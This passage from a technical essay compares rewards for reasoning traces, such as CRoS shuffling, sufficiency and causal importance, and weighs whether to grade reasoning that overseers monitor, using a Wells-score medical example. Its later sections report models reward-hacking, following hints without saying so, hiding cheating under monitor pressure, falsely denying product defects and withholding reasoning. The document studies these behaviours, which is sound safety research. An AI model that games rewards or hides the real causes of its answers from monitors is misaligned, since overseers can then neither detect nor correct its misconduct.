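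To save computation, they measured importance at ten points in the trace instead of after every token. Weights of 1 worked best. Each reward generally improved the other score too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward. Three more runs with the importance reward confirmed this, although the model learned more slowly at first. On tasks that the original model could almost never solve, the added rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy, because these rewards give the model no new information about the task.

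A model could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, which would let the verifier work out the answer without the reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore scored the traces again after removing paraphrases of the question, and still found that sufficiency had improved.

Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, measure inside the network how much the answer depends on the trace. Their method weakens the model's attention to every token in the trace, then adjusts the attention levels over 200 steps to make the correct answer probable again. Tokens whose attention has to be restored matter for the answer, and the reward favours traces made up of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, traces became 44% shorter on school arithmetic and 46% shorter on general-knowledge questions, while the chance of a right answer in four tries changed by less than half a point. Höth and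 colleagues haven't yet tested whether the traces became more faithful, and they warn that the reward may discourage self-correction, because a phrase like "let me rethink" may have little direct influence on the answer.

### CRoS: shuffling the steps

Cutting a trace removes information, and inserting an error adds false information. If the answer then changes, the model may have been using its reasoning, or it may only be responding to the altered content. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two explanations by keeping every step and changing only the order.

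1. The model answers a question eight times. A program treats each line of a trace as a step and skips traces with fewer than four.
2. The program shuffles the steps twice at random. It looks for orders that differ enough from the original, with a Kendall rank correlation of at most 0.3. This measure is 1 for the original order, −1 for the reverse, and about 0 for a typical random order. With four steps, the order 2, 1, 4, 3 scores 0.33 and is too similar, while 3, 1, 4, 2 scores 0 and is acceptable.
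3. A frozen copy of the untrained model calculates how probable the response's answer is after the original trace and after each shuffled one.
4. The program ranks the correct responses by how much shuffling lowered this probability.

The drop is

F = ℓ(original) − average of ℓ(shuffled)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the answer. If ℓ is −0.1 after the original trace and −0.7 and −0.9 after the two shuffled ones, F is 0.7. The size of F varies a lot between questions, so the reward uses only the rank:

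reward = λ × [2 × (rank − 1) / (n − 1) − 1]

Here n is the number of correct responses, and the correct response with the smallest drop has rank 1. With four correct responses and λ = 0.3, the ranking rewards are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, from the smallest drop to the largest. The program adds each one to the 1 point for a right answer and 0.2 for the right format. Wrong answers get no ranking reward, so CRoS adds nothing when all eight responses are wrong.

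Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on number grids and on puzzles about family and work relationships. They then tested it on 100 problems from each of five other kinds of puzzle, such as working out who is lying. In a separate test, they planted hints that pointed to wrong answers.

| Reward added to the outcome reward | Accuracy on unseen puzzles | Hints admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.0% | 20.2% |
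| None (outcome reward only) | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Answer changes when the trace is cut | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| Causal importance | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Answer changes when errors are inserted | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Sufficiency | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% |

CRoS had the highest accuracy and admitted hints most often. The untrained model admitted hints second most often, at 20.2%. On new problems of the kinds used in training, CRoS and the outcome reward both scored 34.5%.

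The gain in accuracy on unseen puzzles is probably smaller than five points. CRoS beat the outcome reward by only 0.2 to 2 points in three comparisons: 44.9% to 43.6% with 500 problems of each kind, 41.0% to 40.8% after training on five kinds of game, and 58.4% to 56.4% with a 12-billion-parameter model. The difference in how often models admitted using a hint is more convincing. Under a stricter count, which required the trace to name the hint's source or the answer the hint gave, CRoS still led by 26.0% to 13.3%.

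### Why the importance reward gave different results

Yu and colleagues found that rewarding causal importance preserved accuracy. In the CRoS experiments, the same kind of reward left the model less accurate on unseen puzzles than before training. The two studies differed in several ways:

| | Yu and colleagues | Yu, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, up to 3 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters |
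| Main test | Kinds of task used in training | Kinds of puzzle not used in training |
| Length limit | 1,024 tokens for the trace | 4,096 tokens for the response |
| Responses that earn the importance reward | All | Only those with right answers |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In the CRoS experiments, the model trained with the importance reward scored 32.5% on the kinds of puzzle used in training, compared with 34.5% for the model trained with the outcome reward and 2.0% for the untrained model. Both studies therefore found that the reward did little harm on tasks like those in training. The CRoS experiments found the loss on unfamiliar puzzles, which Yu and colleagues' reward experiments didn't cover.

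The score of 34.2% also depends on the settings. When Yu, Chen and colleagues gave the importance reward the same ranking and weight as CRoS, it scored 39.4%, above the untrained model but below the outcome reward. When they trained only on number grids, it scored 43.4%, above the outcome reward (39.2%) but below CRoS (45.0%). Its effect on new tasks is therefore unpredictable, but not always harmful.

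Yu, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to how the reward measures importance. If a trace contains little useful information, the model has to guess, and its guess may change wherever the program cuts the trace. The model can therefore earn the reward by writing less. Its traces averaged 316 tokens with the importance reward and 1,890 with the outcome reward. A judge model rated 31% of the steps informative, compared with 52%, and 30% of the traces explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for CRoS.

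Yu and colleagues' importance reward had the opposite effect, producing more concrete steps and calculations. The kind of traces the models wrote beforehand may explain the difference. Outcome-only training had often left Yu and colleagues' models with vague traces, so adding a decisive calculation was a good way to raise the score. The Gemma model already wrote long traces and could raise the average just by dropping whatever came after the answer was settled. Neither study tested this explanation.

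The reward for sensitivity to inserted errors discourages models from correcting them, because a model that repairs the error keeps its answer and so earns less than one that carries the error through to the end. After training with this reward, 12% of traces contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% for the outcome reward. On an arithmetic puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%, whereas with CRoS it was 74%.

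Such words are weak evidence of real self-correction (see "Checking whether the model corrects its own mistakes"), and the model trained this way was still slightly more accurate than the one trained with only an outcome reward. But the incentive is clearly wrong for a model that checks patients' notes, because that model should correct such errors. ReMUL also reduced the use of such words by about 10%, although that could mean the model made fewer mistakes.

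### What CRoS can miss

A model may learn to look dependent on its trace. For example, two Wells traces could describe the same tally, one as "tenderness, 1 point; calf swelling, 1 point; oedema, 1 point" and the other as "that makes one; that makes two; that makes three". Shuffling does more damage to the second, because the last number is no longer the total. The model could therefore raise its CRoS score by changing its phrasing. The score also measures how much the order affects the untrained model, because the frozen copy calculates F. The model in training may come to use its trace quite differently.

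Shuffling also suits only reasoning that has to follow an order. The ten Wells items can come in any order, so a model might need all of them and still get an F close to zero. The ranking of responses by F would then depend mostly on chance, but it would still affect training. If all eight responses are right and equally well formatted, GRPO's usual normalisation turns their ranks into advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, however small the differences in F. An outcome reward would have given all eight an advantage of zero. Yu, Chen and colleagues tested CRoS on puzzles, where one deduction usually leads to the next, and not on checklists.

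Even after CRoS training, the model did not mention about two-thirds of the hints that changed its answer. It mentioned only 13.0% of those in which a user gives an opinion about the answer, its lowest rate for any kind of hint. These hints are the most like the doctor's remark.

The trained model also followed hints more often. The researchers' sycophancy score doubled, from 0.106 for the untrained model to 0.218. If this score is the share of questions on which the model adopts the hinted answer, we can estimate how often it does so silently:

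- Untrained: 0.106 × (1 − 0.202) = 0.08
- CRoS: 0.218 × (1 − 0.340) = 0.14

This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over four kinds of hint, but it suggests that the model followed hints without admitting it more often than before, even though it admitted a larger share of the hints it followed. It also declined unanswerable questions less often. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is more easily influenced by whatever appears in it, and that this may be an unavoidable result of rewarding that reliance.

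A high CRoS score also wouldn't rule out the omission described earlier, where the tally determines the answer but the trace never mentions that the doctor's remark led the model to dismiss a skin infection.

### Rewarding the model for naming what influenced it

A developer could instead reward the model for reporting influences on its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a reward based on a measure called Phi-CCT. Researchers insert a random word or a user's opinion into a question, then record whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. Phi-CCT is the correlation between these two results. If 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80, the correlation is 0.58. A model can't get a high score by mentioning every insertion, as it could under a reward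 for mentioning hints.

Training raised the correlation from near zero to as high as 0.66 for the kinds of insertion and task used in training, and to as high as 0.69 on other tasks. Models rarely improved on kinds of insertion they weren't trained on. Llama-3.1-8B got somewhat better at reporting users' opinions after training only on random words, but training only on users' opinions didn't make it better at reporting random words. Qwen3-8B didn't improve in either case. This is a serious limitation for a hospital, which would need the model to disclose influences that nobody thought to include in training. Any reward for disclosure also acts directly on text that overseers may rely on ("Deciding whether to reward reasoning that overseers will read").

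### Combining dependence with an expert procedure

There seems to be no published experiment that combines a reward for following an expert procedure with a reward for the trace's measured effect on the model's own answer. Han and colleagues come closest, since they multiply a rubric score by the uplift. But their rubric covers general qualities, such as understanding the problem and taking coherent steps, and the uplift comes from a second model. They tested the parts of the reward separately on programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B:

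| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Executor's answer only | 52.3% |
| Answer and rubric score | 51.6% |
| Rubric score × uplift, without the answer | 52.7% |
| Answer and rubric score × uplift | 54.9% |

Adding the rubric score alone gave slightly worse results than leaving it out. The score helped only when the reasoning also had to be useful to the executor, so the same combination is worth trying with an expert's rubric.

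For the Wells score, a developer could multiply the rubric score by a measure of how much the answer depends on the findings. One way to measure this is to take a patient with exactly two points, remove the oedema from both the notes and the trace, and see how much less probable the answer "likely" becomes. This might work better than shuffling the trace, which suits a checklist poorly, or inserting errors, which discourages the model from repairing them, because the model would have no contradiction to correct. But the model could still pass by reading the notes and ignoring its tally, so the developer would also have to change only the trace in some cases, and accept either a changed answer or an explicit correction.

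## Deciding whether to reward reasoning that overseers will read

A process reward can improve a model's reasoning, but it acts on text that people also read to find out what the model is doing. A doctor may read a trace to check a diagnosis. AI developers use other models, called monitors, to search traces for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than causal faithfulness, because a trace can omit some causes of an answer and still give a monitor enough information to recognise the behaviour it is looking for.

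### The case for each side

Supporters of trace rewards can point to findings by Yu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues that training on answers alone can leave traces vague or at odds with the answer. They can also cite GRACE, where step rewards improved both accuracy and grounding. A hospital also gains little from a trace its doctors can't follow, even if training never rewarded the trace itself.

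Opponents of rewarding the reasoning first point to how useful traces are when nobody grades them. OpenAI found that in almost every setting it studied, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. It attributes this partly to training, which doesn't penalise anything the models write in the trace and favours whatever text helps them reach a high-scoring answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) calls the ability to monitor traces a fragile opportunity.

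Models penalised for what they write in their reasoning traces can learn to leave it out. Overseers can easily spot a vague trace, but they may not notice an omission, because a trace that leaves out a problem looks the same as one from a model with no problem to report.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) takes a position between the two. The forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train reasoning traces to "look nice", all else being equal. It also declines to recommend publishing internal traces, because publication would create pressure to tidy them up. But it accepts that future research may favour process supervision even if it reduces monitorability.

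### When a trace reward does harm

Earlier experiments disagreed about whether training on traces makes them less monitorable. Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation in 2026. They divide the total reward into one part that depends only on the final output and another that depends only on the trace. The output reward determines what reasoning the model needs to do, while the trace reward determines which words it should write. The effect on monitorability depends on how the two are related:

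| Relation | Definition | Example of a trace reward | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing a high-scoring trace makes the model do reasoning that improves the output | Points for logically sound steps | Monitorability improves |
| Orthogonal | At least one high-scoring trace also describes the necessary reasoning accurately | Points for writing in capitals | No change |
| In conflict | No high-scoring trace can describe the necessary reasoning | A penalty for mentioning a form of cheating that the output reward favours | Monitorability falls |

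The framework assumes models start with a strong tendency to write down the critical steps of difficult reasoning. It covers only the reasoning a model carries out in its trace, not everything the network computes.

In one experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues trained models with different trace rewards to follow a sequence of coin flips and report the coin's final state. For instance, a coin that starts heads up and is turned over three times ends tails up. To earn the output reward, the model had to keep track of the coin, and the monitor checked the trace for that tracking. When a length penalty conflicted with the task, the model began using abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. Monitorability dropped under conflicting rewards and stayed high under aligned and orthogonal ones. A second experiment, in which the monitor looked for reasoning about planting a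 backdoor in code, showed the same pattern.

The length penalty is an important example, because developers often use one simply to save money. Conflict doesn't require any intention to hide something.

Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to optimise. Some earlier experiments may therefore have found no harm because the training pressure was too weak to overcome the models' tendency to write out their reasoning. The difficulty also means that a short trial without visible damage is weak evidence about a long training run.

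### Applying the framework to the Wells score

Kaufmann and colleagues did not test expert procedures, so applying their work to the Wells score here is an inference. Suppose a developer trains a model to decide whether a patient needs an ultrasound scan, rewarding both the answer and a reasoning trace that follows the score. If the correct answers come from the guideline, working through the score's ten items leads to the rewarded answer, so the two rewards are aligned.

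Now suppose the answers come from hospital records of who had a scan, and one senior doctor orders a scan for nearly everyone. One of this doctor's patients has only one point, but the record says "scan". The model could respond in three ways:

| Trace | Answer | Score on the Wells rubric | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the items and finds one point | No scan | 100% | 0 |
| Explains that this doctor usually orders a scan | Scan | Low | 1 |
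| Goes through the items and finds one point, without mentioning the doctor | Scan | 86% | 1 |

The third response fails only the criterion that the recommended test must follow from the classification. The rewards conflict, and this response still earns the highest total reward, so training favours a trace that includes the score even though the answer depends on the doctor's name.

Using the patients' eventual diagnoses as labels can cause the same problem. In the study of emergency outpatients described earlier, most patients whom the score rated as likely to have a clot did not have one, so a model rewarded for predicting clots will learn to use other information. If the rubric accepts only Wells reasoning, the model loses points for explaining what it used. The developer could avoid this by asking the model for the guideline's recommendation instead of the diagnosis, or by giving it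 credit for stating a reason to depart from the score.

Under the framework, whether a reward is orthogonal or in conflict also depends on how the rubric treats additions. A reward based on MedCEG's graph scores would be orthogonal because the scores don't penalise extra content. A trace could cover the whole reference graph and add that the doctor's habits settled the question, without losing points.

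Before training begins, a developer can check whether the expert procedure conflicts with the reward. A program could apply the Wells score to the training cases and count how often the score's recommendation differs from the rewarded answer. If they differ in 300 of 1,000 cases, the model can't both follow the score and get the reward in those 300. Reading them should show whether the labels follow a cue like the doctor's name.

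### What developers do

OpenAI has advised against grading traces since March 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI researchers recommending against "strong optimization pressure" on the traces of the most advanced reasoning models, though they concede that such pressure may improve performance in the short run. Anthropic says in its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) that it has continued its practice of not training on traces.

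Both companies have accidentally departed from this practice. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the reward function during training, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because staff were unclear about whether they wanted to avoid doing so.

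Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. At a rate of 8%, the chance of finding no exposed trace among the 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. At a rate of 0.01%, the same inspection would find a case only about 1% of the time. Redwood therefore also proposes an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

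Redwood Research praised OpenAI in the same post for apparently avoiding this mistake, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same one. The graders' input had included reasoning traces during part of training for some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. OpenAI found the problem with a new system that scans training runs for graded traces.

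OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much harm. Seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded traces, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than the training of any released model.

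Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Its author estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marks down only those. That would be

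0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 responses in 100,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be a slip.) Such a small share would not change the average scores, but the training run is so large that it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The review puts the chance that the exposure suppressed concerning statements of this kind at about 3%. Monitors would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, but researchers would have lost evidence about its goals. Later models trained on its outputs could also inherit the omission.

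### Losing monitorability without grading the trace

A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor even if graders never see the trace. In 2025, OpenAI studied two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's traces.

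Most of the decrease came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. But the gap persisted in a test that closely resembles the referral remark in the Wells example. When a health question included the patient's opinion, Astra's answers shifted, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged using the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, even though its traces were less informative.

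Astra also has more control over its traces. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary instructions, such as writing their traces only in lowercase letters. Astra complied in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Astra also needs a trace less. The UK AI Security Institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed as a length of time. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6. OpenAI found that the two changes were correlated but has not established the cause. Its *Safety overview* (2026) still describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal, but adds that developers need auditing methods that examine more than the trace.

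Faulty outcome rewards can also make traces less useful to monitors. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with up to 120 billion parameters and rewarded only the final output. In one task, a model scored two responses that people had rated as equally good, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. A correct reward favoured equal scores, but the faulty reward favoured a high score for the Gemini response, whatever the responses contained. The other tasks rewarded the model for exceeding a word limit and for writing code that passed some tests but failed others.

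The models trained with the faulty rewards did what those rewards favoured in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained with the correct rewards. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the violations. The traces mostly still discussed the task as the prompt described it. A more capable monitor didn't help with the Gemini task, because the traces rarely mentioned which model had written a response.

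This resembles the Wells example with faulty hospital labels, except that here nobody rewarded the trace. The framework of aligned and conflicting rewards therefore covers only some monitorability failures. A hospital that removes the Wells rubric but keeps the faulty labels may still get a model that discusses the patient's symptoms but bases its decision on the doctor's name. Yan and Hewitt also repeated the length task without stating the word limit, so the reward no longer contradicted the prompt. Average monitorability was about the same (0.19 compared with 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect).

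### Training traces to be easier to monitor

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that doesn't require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward:

1. During a first training run, save samples of the model's responses with their rewards. Afterwards, select the five questions on which rewards varied most.
2. Have a language model read these responses and write eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. Keep the description that raises the original model's reward most when it appears in the prompt.
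3. Train the original model again, with the description in half of the prompts. Update the model as if the description had never been there, so that it learns to state the objective in its trace without being told.

The monitor then flagged 85% of the violations instead of 18%. But the models still did what the faulty reward favoured in 79% of cases, so the method mainly makes the problem easier to detect. It also led to more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, especially on the Gemini task. For a hospital, the description from the second step may be more useful than the retraining. If the description reads "favours a scan whenever this doctor is on duty", the developer can correct the labels.

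Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for carrying information about the output. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and each trace earns

r = (1/L) × [log p(output | prompt, its own trace) − log (average of p(output | prompt, trace) over all the traces)]

where L is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. If the probability is 0.9 after every trace, the reward is zero. The method concentrates on the least informative traces, and a second term limits how far the outputs that follow a given trace can change. That makes it costly for the model to give ordinary words a private meaning.

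The reward is applied to the trace, so it breaks the rule against training on traces. But because it uses no monitor or list of forbidden content, it doesn't teach the model what would satisfy a particular monitor.

Anwar and colleagues tested it on models whose traces earlier training had made less informative:

| Earlier training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a monitor during programming tasks | Monitor caught 1.4% of cheating; 11.2% of programs were correct | Monitor caught 37.4%; 48.6% were correct |
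| Documents describing a monitor, for a customer-support model | Monitor caught 39.5% of false denials of product defects | Monitor caught 93.1% |

False alarms in the programming test rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model only for longer traces raised the detection rate in the same test to just 3.9%, so length doesn't explain the improvement. In a third test, on a model trained to write shorter traces, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the token savings.

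The reward seems less suitable for a yes-or-no decision like the one in the Wells example. If four sound traces all lead to "DVT likely", the answer is equally probable after each of them and none receives a reward. Longer outputs, such as programs, can vary more. Anwar and colleagues also say that further work is needed to test whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate evasion. They cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when instructed to. Training may make a model more inclined to disclose information but leave it able to withhold it.

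In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to say how an added piece of information affected them. They tested three methods: fine-tuning on traces from a copy of the model that had been prompted to explain the influence, training the model to match a prompted copy's predictions word by word, and reinforcement learning. Average monitorability rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor on one measure, and in 26 on a stricter one. The largest gain was from 46 to 76 out of 100.

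They needed two measures because an answer that agrees with a hint may have had another cause. Suppose 70 of 100 patients are rated "likely" when the notes include the referral remark and 40 when they don't. The remark then caused at least 30 of the 70 ratings, a share of R = 30/70, or 0.43. If a monitor flags 42 of the 70, its detection rate is t = 0.6. The share of remark-caused ratings that it caught lies between

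(t + R − 1)/R = 0.07 and t/R = 1.4, which counts as 1

The monitor may have flagged all 30, or it may have flagged only two of them and 40 other patients whom the model would have rated "likely" anyway.

A drawback for medical use is that the reinforcement learning version would reward a model less for ignoring the referral remark and counting the findings than for following the remark and writing that it did. A response gets +4 if the answer follows the added information and the trace includes a statement that it does, −2 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. Fu and colleagues state that their gains don't establish better causal faithfulness, and they did not test models that were trying to conceal something.

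### What to leave unscored

A developer who wants a model to follow an expert procedure has three main options.

The first is to score only the steps that the model commits to, as Deng and colleagues did with step matching, and leave the thinking before them unscored. In a hospital, the doctor could read the committed Wells tally while a monitor reads the thinking, and a disagreement between the two would be a useful warning. Leaving the thinking unscored reduces the pressure on it, but GRPO still trains it indirectly, and Redwood Research notes that training on outputs can also change traces.

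Developers could also score whole traces, but only in narrow uses. The best candidate is a specialised model with one task, a procedure that a program can largely check, and labels that agree with the procedure. The trace then serves as a worked explanation, and nobody relies on it to discover misconduct. The developer should run the hint tests before and after training, because the rubric score can rise even if the model has stopped reporting what influenced it. It would also be sensible to keep these traces out of the training data for general-purpose models.

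The third option is to leave traces alone. This makes most sense for general-purpose models that act on their own, because their monitors have to look for behaviour that nobody listed in advance. The developer gives up step feedback on problems that the model always fails, and may get traces that are hard to read. The results for Astra and from Yan and Hewitt show that the developer also has to keep measuring monitorability and correcting faulty outcome rewards. Preserving monitorability may also take more computing power. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".
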